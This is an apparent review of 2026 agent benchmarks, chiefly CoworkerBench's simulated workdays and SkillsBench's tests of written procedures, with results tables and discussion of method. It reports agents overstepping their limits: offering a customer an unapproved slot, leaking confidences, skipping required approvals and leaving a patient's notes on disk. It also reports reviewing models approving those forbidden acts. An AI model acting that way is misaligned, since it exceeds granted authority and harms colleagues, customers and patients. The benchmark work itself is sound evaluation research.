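*CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent a job instead of a task. The benchmark has 100 workdays in 60 occupations, including customer service, auditing and logistics. At the start, the agent knows its job title, name and email address, and the location of a folder with the company handbook and notes on current work. Everything else is waiting in its inbox or arrives during the day by email, chat and calendar.

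Language models play the agent's 482 colleagues, each with a role, some authority and goals of their own. A few colleagues can assign the agent work. The others can only make requests, and 68 of them outrank the agent, so an agent that obeys whoever is most senior will make mistakes.

The 100 workdays have 566 checks in total. Most concern something the agent must do, such as sending a correct schedule on time, but 162 (28.6%) concern something it must not do, such as revealing a colleague's private information. At the end of each day, a judge model reads the emails, files and other records from that day and grades each check. The agent succeeds only if it passes all of that day's checks.

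Hidden requirements made many SWE-bench Verified tasks unfair, so CoworkerBench links every check to an email, file or event from which the agent could have learned what was expected. Its designers also wrote a reference workday for each task, which must pass every check, and 690 deliberately wrong versions that must each fail particular checks.

### Keeping the day the same for every agent

In CoworkerBench's simulated day, each model turn advances the clock by 30 seconds, however long it really takes. The clock moves only when the agent acts or chooses to wait. A clock that ran while the model was thinking would penalise slow models and busy servers. Gaia2, another agent benchmark, uses such a clock, and removing the response delay raised one model's score on time-sensitive tasks from 0% to 34.4%.

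An agent may take at most 200 turns, which use 100 simulated minutes in total. The typical workday lasts eight hours, so most of it passes while the agent waits. An agent that misses a deadline has usually done things in the wrong order or waited too long.

The designers also control when colleagues act. A colleague responds when a message or change from the agent reaches them, or when the day's script includes an action for them. Scripted events happen at a set time or when the agent takes a specific action. Colleagues cannot trigger one another's actions. Two agents that do the same things at the same simulated times therefore meet the same scripted events, although the colleagues' replies may differ because a language model writes them.

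In one workday, the agent is a financial analyst who must give the chief financial officer a board presentation by 16:00. The chief marketing officer wants the agent to say that the dashboard's customer acquisition cost, $1,840, is wrong and to change it before she writes to the chief executive at 10:00. She outranks the agent but may only make requests, and she presses it twice in scripted words. The colleague who knows what the figure includes is in a meeting until 11:00, after which he explains that it is right and covers a broader range of costs. An agent fails if it gives in at 09:45 and answers "Most likely yes".

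A run counts only if a program confirms afterward that the scripted events took place and that the colleagues sent their fixed lines word for word. This control makes the test somewhat less realistic, because colleagues never start conversations among themselves and nobody can hold a live meeting.

### The advertising slot

In another workday, the agent is the programming director of a television station. A network broadcast displaces a local show, Football Weekly, which was due at 9 p.m. An advertiser emails at 16:05 to ask whether the show is still on, because a booster club is gathering to watch it. The agent should tell her that it is off or at risk, but must not suggest a replacement time until the general sales manager has agreed in writing. This requirement is in the advertiser's contract, which the agent has in its files.

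GPT-6.2 Astra, the best agent on the benchmark, did this workday three times. On the first attempt, it rebuilt the schedule and informed the newsroom, but it also offered the advertiser a slot that the sales manager had not approved. The advertiser treated the slot as available, and the agent later had to tell her she had no confirmed date. The agent also failed two other checks. The second attempt passed all 12 checks, and the third failed only the check on the unapproved offer.

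Barres and colleagues then showed the two failed attempts to five models, without the checks, and asked whether the agent had handled the day well. Each model read each attempt three times, and all 30 answers were yes. Claude Fable 5.2 reasoned that the slot was the programming director's to schedule. A programming director does decide what goes on air, but an offer of replacement time is also a commercial commitment, and the contract leaves those to the sales manager.

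The same thing happened in a larger sample of 446 runs, where four of the five models flagged only 22% to 38% of the runs that had failed a check. A company that relies on one model to review another's workday without written criteria would probably miss most of these mistakes.

### Success once and success every time

The table shows eight of the eleven models, each at the highest reasoning effort tested. Reasoning effort sets how much a model reasons before it acts. The last column is pass^3.

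| Model | Single run | At least once in three | All three times |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 68.2% | 84.0% | 50.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 57.3% | 81.0% | 36.0% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 55.3% | 69.0% | 40.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 50.0% | 61.0% | 40.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 47.0% | 71.0% | 24.0% |
| Muse Wonder | 35.0% | 50.0% | 22.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 26.0% | 40.0% | 13.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 17.7% | 35.5% | 5.4% |

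Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded at least once on more tasks than GPT-6 Astra did, but it succeeded on all attempts for far fewer tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded on some attempts but not all on 32 tasks, and on 16 of those it did something forbidden during a failed attempt. A faulty offer is harder to correct after it reaches a customer than while it is still a draft.

Agents have improved quickly on CoworkerBench. GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, completed 20.3% of the workdays on a single run, and GPT-6.2 Astra more than tripled that in November. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 each completed about half of TheAgentCompany's tasks with a command line, but only about a fifth of CoworkerBench's workdays. The contrast is suggestive, but the two benchmarks' designers also chose their tasks differently.

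### Which checks agents fail

CoworkerBench classes 238 of its checks as technical, meaning the agent can pass them alone with what it was given, and 328 as organizational. Averaged over the eleven models, agents passed 92.8% of the technical checks and 69.7% of the organizational ones. They did worst on 74 organizational checks that concern discretion and fairness, such as keeping a confidence or raising a colleague's mistake in private, passing 61.3% of them.

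CoworkerBench shows that agents can become unreliable on technically easy tasks once other people are involved. On tasks with both technical and organizational checks, the agent had passed every technical check in 79% of the failed runs by the three strongest configurations. The gap between the two kinds of check does not prove that organizational work is harder for agents in general. CoworkerBench deliberately uses workdays with easy technical content, which partly explains the high technical scores.

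When agents failed a check on discretion, the most common mistake was to reveal a secret through the way they refused to share it. For example, an agent asked about a colleague's future might say that it can't comment until Friday's announcement, which tells the person asking that there will be an announcement.

### More reasoning and more capability

Nine of the models ran at both low effort and their highest setting. On checks that require an action, more reasoning reduced the failure rate from 17.9% to 12.5%, a cut of 30%. On checks that forbid an action, it reduced the rate from 27.9% to 25.1%, a cut of 10%. Much of the improvement on required actions came from agents being about half as likely to sign off early, wait past a deadline or never send what they had prepared.

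The difference between the two reductions is less certain than it appears from the percentages. Within tasks that have both kinds of check, failures fell by only 2.0 percentage points more for required actions than for forbidden ones, a borderline result (p = 0.052). A real difference is plausible, though, because further reasoning may not stop an agent from doing something forbidden if it thinks the act is right. When the five reviewing models overlooked a failed check that human reviewers had rated fair, they described the forbidden act and called it right in 39% of cases.

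Barres and colleagues also asked whether generally stronger models do better on every kind of check. They used Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines dozens of benchmarks into one score per model. Across 15 models, the index had a 0.87 correlation with the pass rate on all checks except the 36 about keeping confidences, but only a 0.30 correlation with the pass rate on those 36. A buyer could therefore use the index to guess which model would get most of the work done, but not which would best keep confidences.

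Random noise does not explain the low correlation of 0.30. A model's failure rate on half of the confidence tasks predicts its rate on the other half well (reliability 0.74), and correcting for noise raises the correlation only to about 0.35 (0.30 / √0.74).

The choice of models matters more. The designers had used four models to select the tasks, and three of those leaked the most of all the models tested, while the fourth leaked the least. Excluding these four and the newer versions of two of them leaves nine models, for which the correlations are 0.75 and 0.43, a difference that is no longer statistically significant. Stronger models do keep more confidences: the three strongest configurations failed 31.4% of these checks, and the three weakest failed 48.2%. The evidence supports testing discretion separately, but 36 checks are too few to show how weak its link with general capability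 is.

### Professionals in the same seat

Few agent benchmarks measure how well people do the same work. CoworkerBench had 54 American professionals in business and financial operations, with five to ten years' experience, take the agent's place in 36 of its workdays. They had the same messages and simulated colleagues. Their clock ran eight times faster than real time, so a day took up to an hour.

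People who worked alone passed 39.6% of the checks and completed 6.2% of the workdays. With an AI assistant, the same group's pass rate on the checks was about 20 percentage points higher. The table compares people with agents on the 27 tasks for which the researchers could match individual checks. People had the assistant on about two-thirds of those workdays.

| Kind of check | Professionals | Average of eleven models | GPT-6.2 Astra |
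|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | 69% | 95% | 98% |
| Organizational, without discretion and fairness | 53% | 74% | 95% |
| Discretion and fairness | 56% | 57% | 80% |

The conditions favoured the agents. The people were new to the company and short of time, while an agent's turn counts as 30 seconds whether it reads one line or a whole handbook. The assistant could not open spreadsheets or documents. The figures therefore do not show that agents outperform experienced staff in their own offices. On discretion and fairness, the average agent did no better than these people despite its advantages, so people in a familiar job would probably beat it. But that comparison rests on only 20 checks, and GPT-6.2 Astra was clearly ahead.

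The study also provides some evidence on whether the checks are reasonable. People explained 286 of the checks they had missed, and said they would have met, or probably would have met, 204 of them in their own jobs. This suggests that they accepted the standard, but it is weak evidence about their own behaviour, because their estimates of how well they had done were unrelated to their results and 27 points too high on average. Some also found the rules about hierarchy stricter than those at their own workplaces.

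### How the tasks and the grader affect the scores

Coding agents generated 3,354 candidate tasks, and researchers accepted 100 after reviewing and revising the most promising. Each accepted task was one that at least one of four models had failed at least once, and all four had failed 46 of them. Scores on CoworkerBench are therefore probably lower than they would be on a random sample of such workdays, and a 50% pass^3 does not mean that an agent would mishandle half of its days in a real job.

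The task selection may also distort the ranking. The designers selected tasks using GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Claude Fable 5.1, so the first three were tested on tasks kept partly because of those models' own failures. GPT-6.2 Astra was not used in the selection, which may explain part of its 18-point lead over GPT-6 Astra on a single run.

One model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, plays every colleague, grades every check and is also among the models tested. To test whether this matters, Barres and colleagues had GPT-6.2 Astra grade 60 runs from 30 of the tasks, three times each. It reached the same verdict in 178 of 180 cases, and there was no sign that DeepSeek had favoured its own runs.

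Replacing DeepSeek with Kimi K3.1 or GPT-6.2 Astra as the model that played the colleagues did not significantly change the scores of three agents. But with 30 tasks, the comparison could easily miss a ten-point change. In τ²-bench, changing the model that played the customer moved some scores by more than 20 points. The set of tasks an agent completed also changed more than the number it completed.

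Human reviewers found the judge slightly lenient. After discussion, they failed 8 of the 73 runs it had passed and passed none of the runs it had failed. The published success rates may therefore be somewhat too high, whereas the selection of hard tasks lowers them.

### ORGWorld and SWE-CoWork

A second benchmark of simulated workdays, *ORGWorld* (Wong, 2026), followed in December. It simulates 56 companies, each with nine business systems, a handbook and 15 simulated colleagues. During a nine-hour day, the agent has to handle routine duties and a cross-department project, parts of which only its colleagues can complete. New events arrive as it works. It succeeds only if it completes all its duties and does nothing the rules prohibit.

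On ORGWorld, Claude Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the workdays (39 of 56) and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4% (31 of 56). Thirteen of the 18 models were below 20%. On CoworkerBench, Fable 5.2 scored 57.3% on a single run and Gemini 4 Carbon scored 55.3%. With only 56 workdays, the margin of error for Fable's ORGWorld score is about 12 points either way, so its scores on the two benchmarks are similar. On both, a few recent models are far ahead of many others.

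Software checks the results in ORGWorld, so its scores do not depend on a judge model's opinion, but software would struggle to recognise when an agent gives away a secret by hinting. According to Barres et al., ORGWorld's colleagues follow scripts that its designers wrote, which makes them more predictable than CoworkerBench's and less able to press the agent in unexpected ways.

A third benchmark suggests that working with other people is not always the main difficulty. *SWE-CoWork* (Lei, Liu et al., 2026) gives coding agents 101 programming assignments in a simulated company with 26 colleagues. Each agent starts with a short brief and must collect the full requirements from colleagues and records. The two leading models passed about 63% of the tests that check the new behaviour, but completed fewer than 8% of the assignments. When GPT-6 Astra and another model, Seed Evolving, received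 all the requirements in advance, they passed about 16 percentage points more of these tests but completed no more assignments.

Missing information therefore explained part of the unfinished work, but the agents also failed to carry out requirements they had obtained. Claude Opus 5.5 put 93% of its first questions to the right colleague but obtained only 64% of the requirements that colleagues held. Agents did not follow up when a colleague put off answering. Of the requirements that agents reported as completed, 31% failed their tests.

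## SkillsBench: whether agents can use a procedure they are given

A company can write down in advance some of what an agent in CoworkerBench has to learn from colleagues. One common format for this is the Skill, a folder of instructions for carrying out a class of tasks. Anthropic introduced Skills in October 2025, and by mid-2026 public collections listed about two million. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much good Skills help agents.

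### What a Skill contains

Every Skill has a SKILL.md file, which contains the Skill's name, a one-line description and then instructions in ordinary language. The folder can also hold scripts for the agent to run, reference documents and templates. About 60% of the 767,430 Skills that Li and colleagues downloaded have only the SKILL.md file. The median SKILL.md is about 1,200 tokens long, or roughly two pages.

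In one SkillsBench task, the agent receives river-flow records from the US Geological Survey and has to identify the stations at risk of flooding. At first, it sees only the name and description of each available Skill, which keeps long instructions out of the model's context until it needs them. The agent might open a Skill described as estimating how often floods of a given size recur. The file contains the statistical distribution that the Survey uses for floods, the exact calls to a Python library, and guidance on interpreting the parameters. The agent then writes its program.

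Without the Skill, agents used simple thresholds or fitted the wrong distribution, and 1.9% of runs succeeded. With it, 68.5% did.

A Skill differs from a tool, a prompt or a retrieved document because it supplies a reusable procedure and can include the programs that carry it out. The Python library is a tool that can calculate with many distributions, but its documentation does not explain which one a hydrologist would choose. A prompt could explain that, but it applies to one request and includes no files. Retrieved text usually supplies facts, such as the height of a past flood. These categories overlap, because an opened Skill is also text in the model's context, and many Skills contain facts.

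### The same task with and without Skills

SkillsBench has 87 tasks in eight domains. Li and colleagues selected the tasks from 400 submissions, and they estimate that 53 would take a human specialist one to four hours and 28 would take longer. Each task has a program that tests the result and its own container, which is an isolated copy of a computer system with the necessary data.

Agents attempted every task both with the instruction alone and with a folder of Skills for that task added to the container. Most tasks had one to three Skills. The instruction never mentioned a Skill, so the agent had to notice that one applied. To keep Skills from containing the answers, an automatic check rejected any that included the task's file names, constants or expected outputs.

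Li and colleagues tested 15 models in four harnesses, making 18 model-harness combinations. They ran each combination on each task three times with Skills and three times without, for a total of 9,396 runs. The model, harness, task and container were the same in both conditions, so the difference in pass rate measures what the Skills contributed.

A difference in percentage points is hard to compare between models, because a model that already passes 90% of tasks can gain at most 10 points. Normalized gain, a measure from research on physics teaching, corrects for this. If the pass rate is p₀ without Skills and p₁ with them, the largest possible gain is 1 − p₀ and the actual gain is p₁ − p₀. Their ratio is the normalized gain:

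g = (p₁ − p₀) / (1 − p₀)

GPT-5.5 in the open-source harness OpenHands went from 51.5% to 67.3%. It gained 15.8 of a possible 48.5 points, so its normalized gain, g, is 32.6%. MiniMax M3 gained 23.3 points, from 29.7% to 53.0%, but its normalized gain is almost the same, 33.2%.

Normalized gain treats all remaining failures as equally easy to fix, although a strong model's remaining failures are probably on the hardest tasks. It is also a net figure, so if Skills fix ten failing runs and break four passing ones, only six count.

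### How much Skills helped

All 18 combinations did better with Skills. The mean pass rate rose from 33.9% to 50.5%, and the average normalized gain was 25.5%. The table includes the models with the largest and smallest gains and the three models that ran in two harnesses. Its last column gives the share of runs in which the agent opened at least one of the task's Skills.

| Model | Harness | Without Skills | With Skills | Gain (points) | Opened a Skill |
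|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Codex | 46.8% | 66.5% | 19.7 | 99.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenHands | 51.5% | 67.3% | 15.8 | 92.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Code | 43.0% | 61.2% | 18.2 | 68.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | OpenHands | 42.1% | 53.1% | 11.1 | 74.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini CLI | 36.0% | 60.8% | 24.8 | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | OpenHands | 33.8% | 52.8% | 19.0 | 54.0% |
| GLM 5.1 | OpenHands | 32.7% | 58.4% | 25.7 | 76.2% |
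| Claude Opus 4.8 | OpenHands | 45.7% | 54.1% | 8.4 | 83.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | OpenHands | 16.0% | 20.1% | 4.1 | 46.4% |

Claude Opus 4.7 did about equally well in Claude Code and OpenHands without Skills, but with Skills it scored eight points higher in Claude Code. Testing only without Skills would have missed this difference. Each pass rate has a margin of error of about six points either way, so the eight-point gap could be chance, but all three models gained more from Skills in their own developer's harness than in OpenHands.

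Gemini 3.1 Pro may have gained less in OpenHands partly because it opened a Skill in only about half of its runs. This cannot explain the result for Opus 4.7, which opened Skills slightly more often in OpenHands.

A weaker model with Skills can match a stronger one without them. MiniMax M2.7 scored 34.9% with Skills, while GLM 5.1 scored 32.7% without them. But a company that has the Skills can give them to either model, and GLM 5.1 leads by more than 23 points when both have them.

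Scores on natural science tasks rose the most, by 28.8 points, from 42.0% to 70.8%. Software engineering rose 11.6 points and mathematics and operations research 9.7. Li and colleagues suggest that training already covers programming well, so a written procedure adds less. Each domain has only 5 to 16 tasks, so a few tasks can move its average considerably.

The gains also varied between tasks. On a task about replaying requests to a language model's cache, one of 54 runs succeeded without Skills and 51 with them. On 13 tasks, the pass rate was lower with Skills. Li and colleagues attribute this partly to Skills that steer agents towards a heavy method when a simple one would do. But the largest drop was 7.4 percentage points, or four runs out of 54, which could easily be chance.

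The five tasks with the longest Skills gained 0.7 points on average, while tasks with short or medium-length Skills gained about 20. Length may not be the cause, because the comparison is between different tasks, and a task that needs a long manual may be harder to help with. SkillsBench did not rerun the same tasks with shortened versions of the long Skills.

### Failures after the agent has opened the Skill

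GPT-5.5 in Codex opened a Skill in 259 of its 261 runs but failed about a third of them. Based on the counts that Li and colleagues publish, the agent had opened at least one relevant Skill in about 65% of the failed runs across all 18 combinations. Finding the procedure was therefore often not the obstacle, although an agent that opens a file may not follow it.

Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Agent Skills*, had a model distil earlier agent runs into Skills, then compared 528 matched sets of runs with and without the Skills. A judge model classified how the Skill had affected each run. The Skill had given the agent a usable procedure, such as an order of steps or a list of checks, in 65.7% of cases, and had supplied knowledge the agent lacked in only 4.5%.

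When agents had a Skill, failures in setting up the software fell from 5.3% of runs to 0.2%, and failures from a wrong output format fell from 7.4% to 3.2%. Failures from a wrong algorithm barely changed, from 8.3% to 7.4%. In 10.0% of runs with a Skill, the agent ignored the guidance or misapplied it, for example by keeping an assumption that no longer held.

The overall success rate rose only from 59.1% to 61.9%, far less than in SkillsBench. One reason may be that a Skill distilled from agents' own runs is unlikely to contain a method that none of those runs used, whereas the flood Skill did contain such a method. Some of Jiang and colleagues' Skills also came mostly or entirely from failed runs. On Terminal-Bench 2, GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded 59.4% of the time without help, 75.5% with Skills from five successful runs, and 51.6% with Skills from five failed ones.

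### Skills that agents write for themselves

Li and colleagues also tested whether agents could write their own Skills. One agent read the task and wrote Skills for it without solving it, and a fresh agent then attempted the task with only those Skills. Pass rates were lower than without any Skills, by 8.1 points for Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code, 11.3 for GPT-5.5 in Codex and 11.5 for Gemini 3.1 Pro in Gemini CLI. Skills written by people raised the same three pass rates by 18 to 25 points.

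Li and colleagues read some of the failed and successful runs and found several problems with Skills that agents had written themselves. In 10 of 12 runs by Codex and Gemini CLI, the second agent never mentioned the new Skills. In one Claude Code task, writing the Skill used up the run before the agent produced a solution. When an agent did use a self-written Skill, it sometimes repeated a confidently stated mistake. In a task about the mass of a 3D-scanned object, the Skill included an instruction to convert from millimetres, which made the answer wrong by a factor of a thousand. The maintainers later changed that task's tests to accept the millimetre reading as well.

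The experiment is weak evidence about how well agents write procedures, since many of the procedures went unread. An unread Skill should leave the pass rate roughly unchanged, so the audit doesn't fully explain the drop.

Agents do better when they save a procedure that has already worked. *SkillCraft* (Chen, Gai and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 126 tasks that repeat the same work for several items, such as analysing the history of five code repositories. The agent works through one item step by step, saves the successful sequence of tool calls as code, and runs that code on the remaining items. The paper calls this saved code a Skill, and it includes no written instructions.

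GPT-5.2 completed 109 tasks without saved code and 114 with it. On the tasks it completed both ways, its average token use fell from 1.23 million to 0.26 million. Saved code therefore mainly reduced token use, and it would probably help less with less repetitive work.

Letting saved procedures call one another lowered GPT-5.2's success rate from 90% to 79%, because an error in a low-level procedure spread to everything built on it. In one case, a procedure that fetched data about dog breeds left a field empty for a rare breed, and the procedure that used its output crashed.

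Results also depended on which model wrote the code. On eight hard tasks, four models each used code written by the others. Code by Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked for all four and cut their token use by 54% to 81%. With code by MiniMax-M2.1, the change in token use ranged from an 18% decrease to a 48% increase.

### Why the average gain may be too high

SkillsBench's reviewers ran candidate tasks with and without Skills and rejected those where Skills made no measurable difference. This is reasonable for comparing how well agents use Skills, but it makes the 16.6-point average a poor estimate of how much Skills help in general. Suppose Skills raise the pass rate by 30 points on half of all candidate tasks and have no effect on the other half. The true average is 15 points, but the average after dropping the second half is 30. Li and colleagues do not estimate how much this selection raises the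 average in SkillsBench.

The Skills in the benchmark were also better than usual, averaging 10.1 on a 12-point quality scale, compared with 6.2 for public Skills generally. Li and colleagues acknowledge that some of the gain could come from the extra text that agents with Skills had to read, an effect that a control with irrelevant text of the same length would help to measure.

Shaposhnikov, Gorinova and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Evaluating Agentic Skills at Scale*, started from the Skills instead of the tasks. They collected about 500 Skills from roughly 100 organisations, had agents generate about 1,000 tasks that the Skills should help with, and tested 19 combinations of agent and model. A judge model scored each run separately on completing the task and on following the Skill.

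One task is to repair a script that uses an outdated command-line program from Hugging Face. The Skill specifies the command "hf auth whoami" to check the user's identity. A script that does this another way might work but would lose points for not following the Skill. On this measure, Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 88.0 out of 100, the open-weight GLM 5.1 scored 85.0, and several cheaper models scored between 57 and 60.

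These tasks were built to suit the Skills, so this study also doesn't show how often a Skill helps with an ordinary request. The researchers work for Tessl, which runs a Skill registry and so has a commercial interest in the subject.

### Choosing and combining Skills from a large collection

In SkillsBench, an agent chooses among a few Skills, all meant for its task. Jiang and colleagues made the choice harder by mixing the right Skills with unrelated or similar ones, in pools of 5 to 100. As the pools grew, the share of opened Skills that belonged to the task fell from 29.6% to 3.3%, averaged over two agents. The success rate hardly changed, at 36.4% with the smallest pools and 39.3% with the largest.

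Agents with 100 Skills still opened more than half of the right ones, so the low share means they also opened many others. Their success rate may have held up because related Skills helped too, or because the right Skills made little difference. The experiment only compared pools of different sizes, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

Similar Skills cause more trouble than numerous ones. Jiang and colleagues also had a search program rank the Skills by how closely their descriptions matched the task. In pools of 100, a correct Skill ranked first 93.2% of the time when the distractors were dissimilar and 53.4% of the time when they were similar.

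Many jobs need several Skills in sequence. A teaching package on calculus, for instance, might use one Skill to make an animation and another to lay out a handout that refers to it. Li, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Organizing, Orchestrating, and Benchmarking Agent Skills at Ecosystem Scale*, built a system for such work and tested it with collections of 200, 1,000 and 200,000 Skills. The system sorts the Skills into a tree of categories, and a model works down the tree to choose up to eight. The system then plans which Skill's output feeds into which.

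A judge model compared agents' results on 30 tasks, two at a time. At every collection size, agents with a plan beat an agent that had the whole collection but no plan, and both did better overall than an agent with no Skills. Giving the agent without a plan exactly the right Skills narrowed the gap, but agents with a plan still did better.

Li, Mu and their colleagues conclude that combining Skills in a structured way is the key to using them well. But Claude Opus 4.5 both wrote the plans and served as the judge, while the agent without a plan ran entirely on the weaker Claude Sonnet 4.5. Part of the advantage may therefore come from the stronger model's help rather than the structure.

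### Conditions and exceptions inside a Skill

An agent can use a Skill to finish a task and still break the Skill's rules. *SLBench* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a Skill for software that processes clinical notes, which requires the software to delete the notes and session files afterwards, even if an error occurs. One agent updated the upload feature but left a patient's note and summary on the disk. Its work would have passed tests that covered only the upload.

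The deletion rule is a postcondition, a step without which the work is incomplete. Chen, Wang and their colleagues distinguish eight such relations between instructions, including preconditions (get approval before sending), exceptions (skip the review only in an emergency) and fallbacks (undo the release if it fails). They found at least one of the eight in about 70% of more than 5,000 public Skills. From these they built 86 test cases, each with a realistic request, a folder of files and a program that checks for evidence of a violation.

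Four of the six models violated the target rule in 39.5% to 57.0% of cases. The published rates for the other two are 70.2% for GPT-5.5 and 35.1% for Claude Opus 4.7, but neither matches a whole number of cases out of 86, so these models were probably tested on fewer cases. The four models had much more trouble with preconditions than with fallbacks. They acted before meeting a precondition in 57% to 86% of precondition cases and mishandled the fallback in 9% to 18% of fallback cases.

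The wording of the Skills explains only some of the violations. Three people read 12 of the cases and found none of them ambiguous. When the researchers rewrote those 12 Skills to make the conditions more prominent, violations fell from 11 to 5. In a separate test on 11 cases that GPT-5.5 had failed, they told it to list the Skill's conditions before starting and to check the list before finishing, and four violations remained.

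The rates describe deliberately difficult cases, not ordinary use. Chen, Wang and their colleagues chose rules whose violation would do serious harm, and some requests add pressure, such as asking the agent to "unblock this". Their program also counts a run as a violation whenever it finds evidence of unsafe behavior, even if it also finds evidence of compliance. In a sample of 16 runs, counting those mixed cases as compliant would have halved the violation rate from 37.5% to 18.8%.

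### Robot Skills and what they replace

*Embodied Skill Bench* (2026) extends the idea to robots. Of its 250 Skills, 133 are for actions such as grasping, 20 are for perception, and 97 give advice on planning and recovery. Many of the action Skills call ready-made robot policies. The 100 test cases are tasks from LIBERO, the simulated robot-arm benchmark, with changes such as new wording or swapped positions. Each of four agents attempted every case once with its own direct controls and once with only the Skills.

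| Agent | Direct controls | Skills only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 92% | 61% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 44% | 64% |
| Kimi K3 | 43% | 62% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 11% | 63% |

With only the Skills, all four agents scored within three points of one another, which suggests that the Skills, not the agents, limited their success. The three weaker agents also used 58% to 85% fewer tokens.

GPT-6 Astra's fall of 31 points doesn't show that Skills harm a strong model, because this test took away the direct controls it used well. SkillsBench instead added Skills to what the agent already had. When GPT-6 Astra had both Skills and direct controls, and could ignore the Skills, it completed 85% of the cases with 14.1% fewer tokens than with direct controls alone. The test ran each case only once per setup, so the remaining seven-point gap in completion rate is uncertain.

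In a third arrangement, GPT-6 Astra planned and a small decision model named Jev chose the individual movements. Together they completed 81% of the cases and averaged 8.7 minutes per case, compared with 20.5 minutes with direct controls.

GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate depended heavily on how its Skills were chosen. It completed 36% of the cases with Skills from a keyword search, 42% when a program matched descriptions by meaning, and 63% when it picked the Skills itself. With a fixed set of ten, which imitates an existing robot system, it completed 77% but took about three times as long per case as when it picked its own. On seven cases, matching by meaning returned relevant advice but no Skill that could move the robot, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed all seven.

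## What the cases share, where they differ, and whether one score predicts another

The eight cases differ mainly in how much the agent has to find out for itself, which Xu and colleagues call openness in their survey of work agents. The table lists one benchmark from each case, and its last column shows what researchers varied while keeping the tasks the same.

| Benchmark | Who picks the tools | Who picks the materials | Other people | Written procedure | Runs per task | What researchers varied |
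|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ThinkingBox | Designers | Designers | Simulated customer | Company policy | 20 | One model's training |
| SWE-bench Verified | Harness | Designers | None | None | Usually 1 | Harness |
| LIBERO-Agent | Designers | Agent, from the robot's sensors | None | None | 3 | What the robot senses |
| General AgentBench | Agent, from 301 | Designers | Simulated customer in some tasks | Policy in some tasks | 3 | Set of tools |
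| CocoaBench | Agent | Agent, mostly from the web | None | None | 1 | Harness and tools |
| WorkWorlds | Harness | Expert or agent | None | Only among the files | 2 to 4 | Files |
| CoworkerBench | Designers | Agent, partly from colleagues | Simulated colleagues | Company handbook | 3 | Reasoning effort, and the model playing the colleagues |
| SkillsBench | Harness | Designers | None | Skills in half the runs | 3 | Skills |

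In all eight cases, the success criteria were set in advance and the agent's responsibility ended with the run. None of them tests whether an agent can look after something for three months. CoworkerBench comes closest to an integrated workflow, because the agent has to find its materials, apply a handbook and deal with colleagues. But it supplies the tools, and the technical work on its chosen days is easy by design. CocoaBench has harder technical work but gives the agent no one to ask.

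### Gaps with a known cause

The cause of a gap between two scores is clear only if the testers changed one condition and kept the tasks, models and grading the same. Hua and Lian did this in WorkWorlds, where the share of criteria agents passed was 8.7 points lower with all of an employee's files than with an expert's selection. SkillsBench did it too, and written procedures raised the pass rate by 16.6 points on the tasks its designers selected. The drop in scores on General AgentBench when agents had 301 tools is harder to interpret because their instructions also changed.

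The averages hide large differences between models, so changing the conditions can also change how the models rank. A rank correlation measures how similarly two tests order the same models. It is 1 if the orders are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. For the ten models in General AgentBench, average scores with separate tools and with shared tools have a rank correlation of 0.72, even though the tasks are the same.

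Other gaps are between scores on tasks that nobody matched. Agents in CoworkerBench did much better on technical checks than on organizational ones, but the two groups of checks test different things. A controlled test would run each workday twice, once with colleagues holding the information and approvals, and once with all of it in the agent's folder from the start. SWE-CoWork did something similar for coding, and agents that had the requirements in advance finished no more assignments than the others.

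The measured gaps also can't be added together to estimate how much worse an agent would do in a real office, because the effects may depend on each other. An agent with a good written procedure may need fewer files, and a long tool list may do more harm when the agent also has to search for its materials. None of these studies removed several kinds of help separately and then together, which would show how the effects combine.

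### Scores that predict each other poorly

The missing conditions would matter less to someone choosing a model if separate tests still ranked models correctly. *APTBench* (Qin, Xi and colleagues, 2025) compared up to 12 models' scores on general tests of knowledge, mathematics and short coding problems with their scores on SWE-bench Verified, Terminal-Bench and τ²-bench. The correlations were weak, and most were negative. Six models that scored between 86 and 88 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, were spread over 30 points on SWE-bench Verified.

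Part of the weakness comes from comparing different versions of the models. The general scores are for base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions and act as agents, while the agent scores are for the finished versions. Training that improves an agent after the base stage therefore affects only the agent scores.

Qin and colleagues then turned successful agent runs into 5,982 short questions that a base model can answer, such as choosing the next step in a repair. Scores on these questions had a much stronger positive correlation with SWE-bench Verified scores. Some of the questions came from SWE-bench tasks, which makes this less surprising, but the questions about web research also predicted the coding scores.

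A lead on a benchmark may not matter to the people who use the agent. Chen, Malhotra and colleagues (2026), in *How can we assess human-agent interactions?*, collected star ratings from people using OpenHands for their own programming. The study covered 36,000 sessions by 15,000 users, who rated about 5% of the sessions. The researchers randomly assigned conversations to Claude 3.7 Sonnet or Claude Sonnet 4, and in a later test to Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-5. For seven kinds of task, they compared the difference between the two models' ratings with the difference between their scores on a similar benchmark.

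The correlation was 0.66 between the two Claude models, so the newer model tended to gain most with users where it had gained most on benchmarks. Between Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5, Chen and colleagues report −0.11 in their text and −0.18 in their table. The seven pairs of numbers in that table give about +0.30, so the sign is unclear. Each correlation rests on only seven points, and even the 0.66 has a 95% interval from about −0.2 to 0.9.

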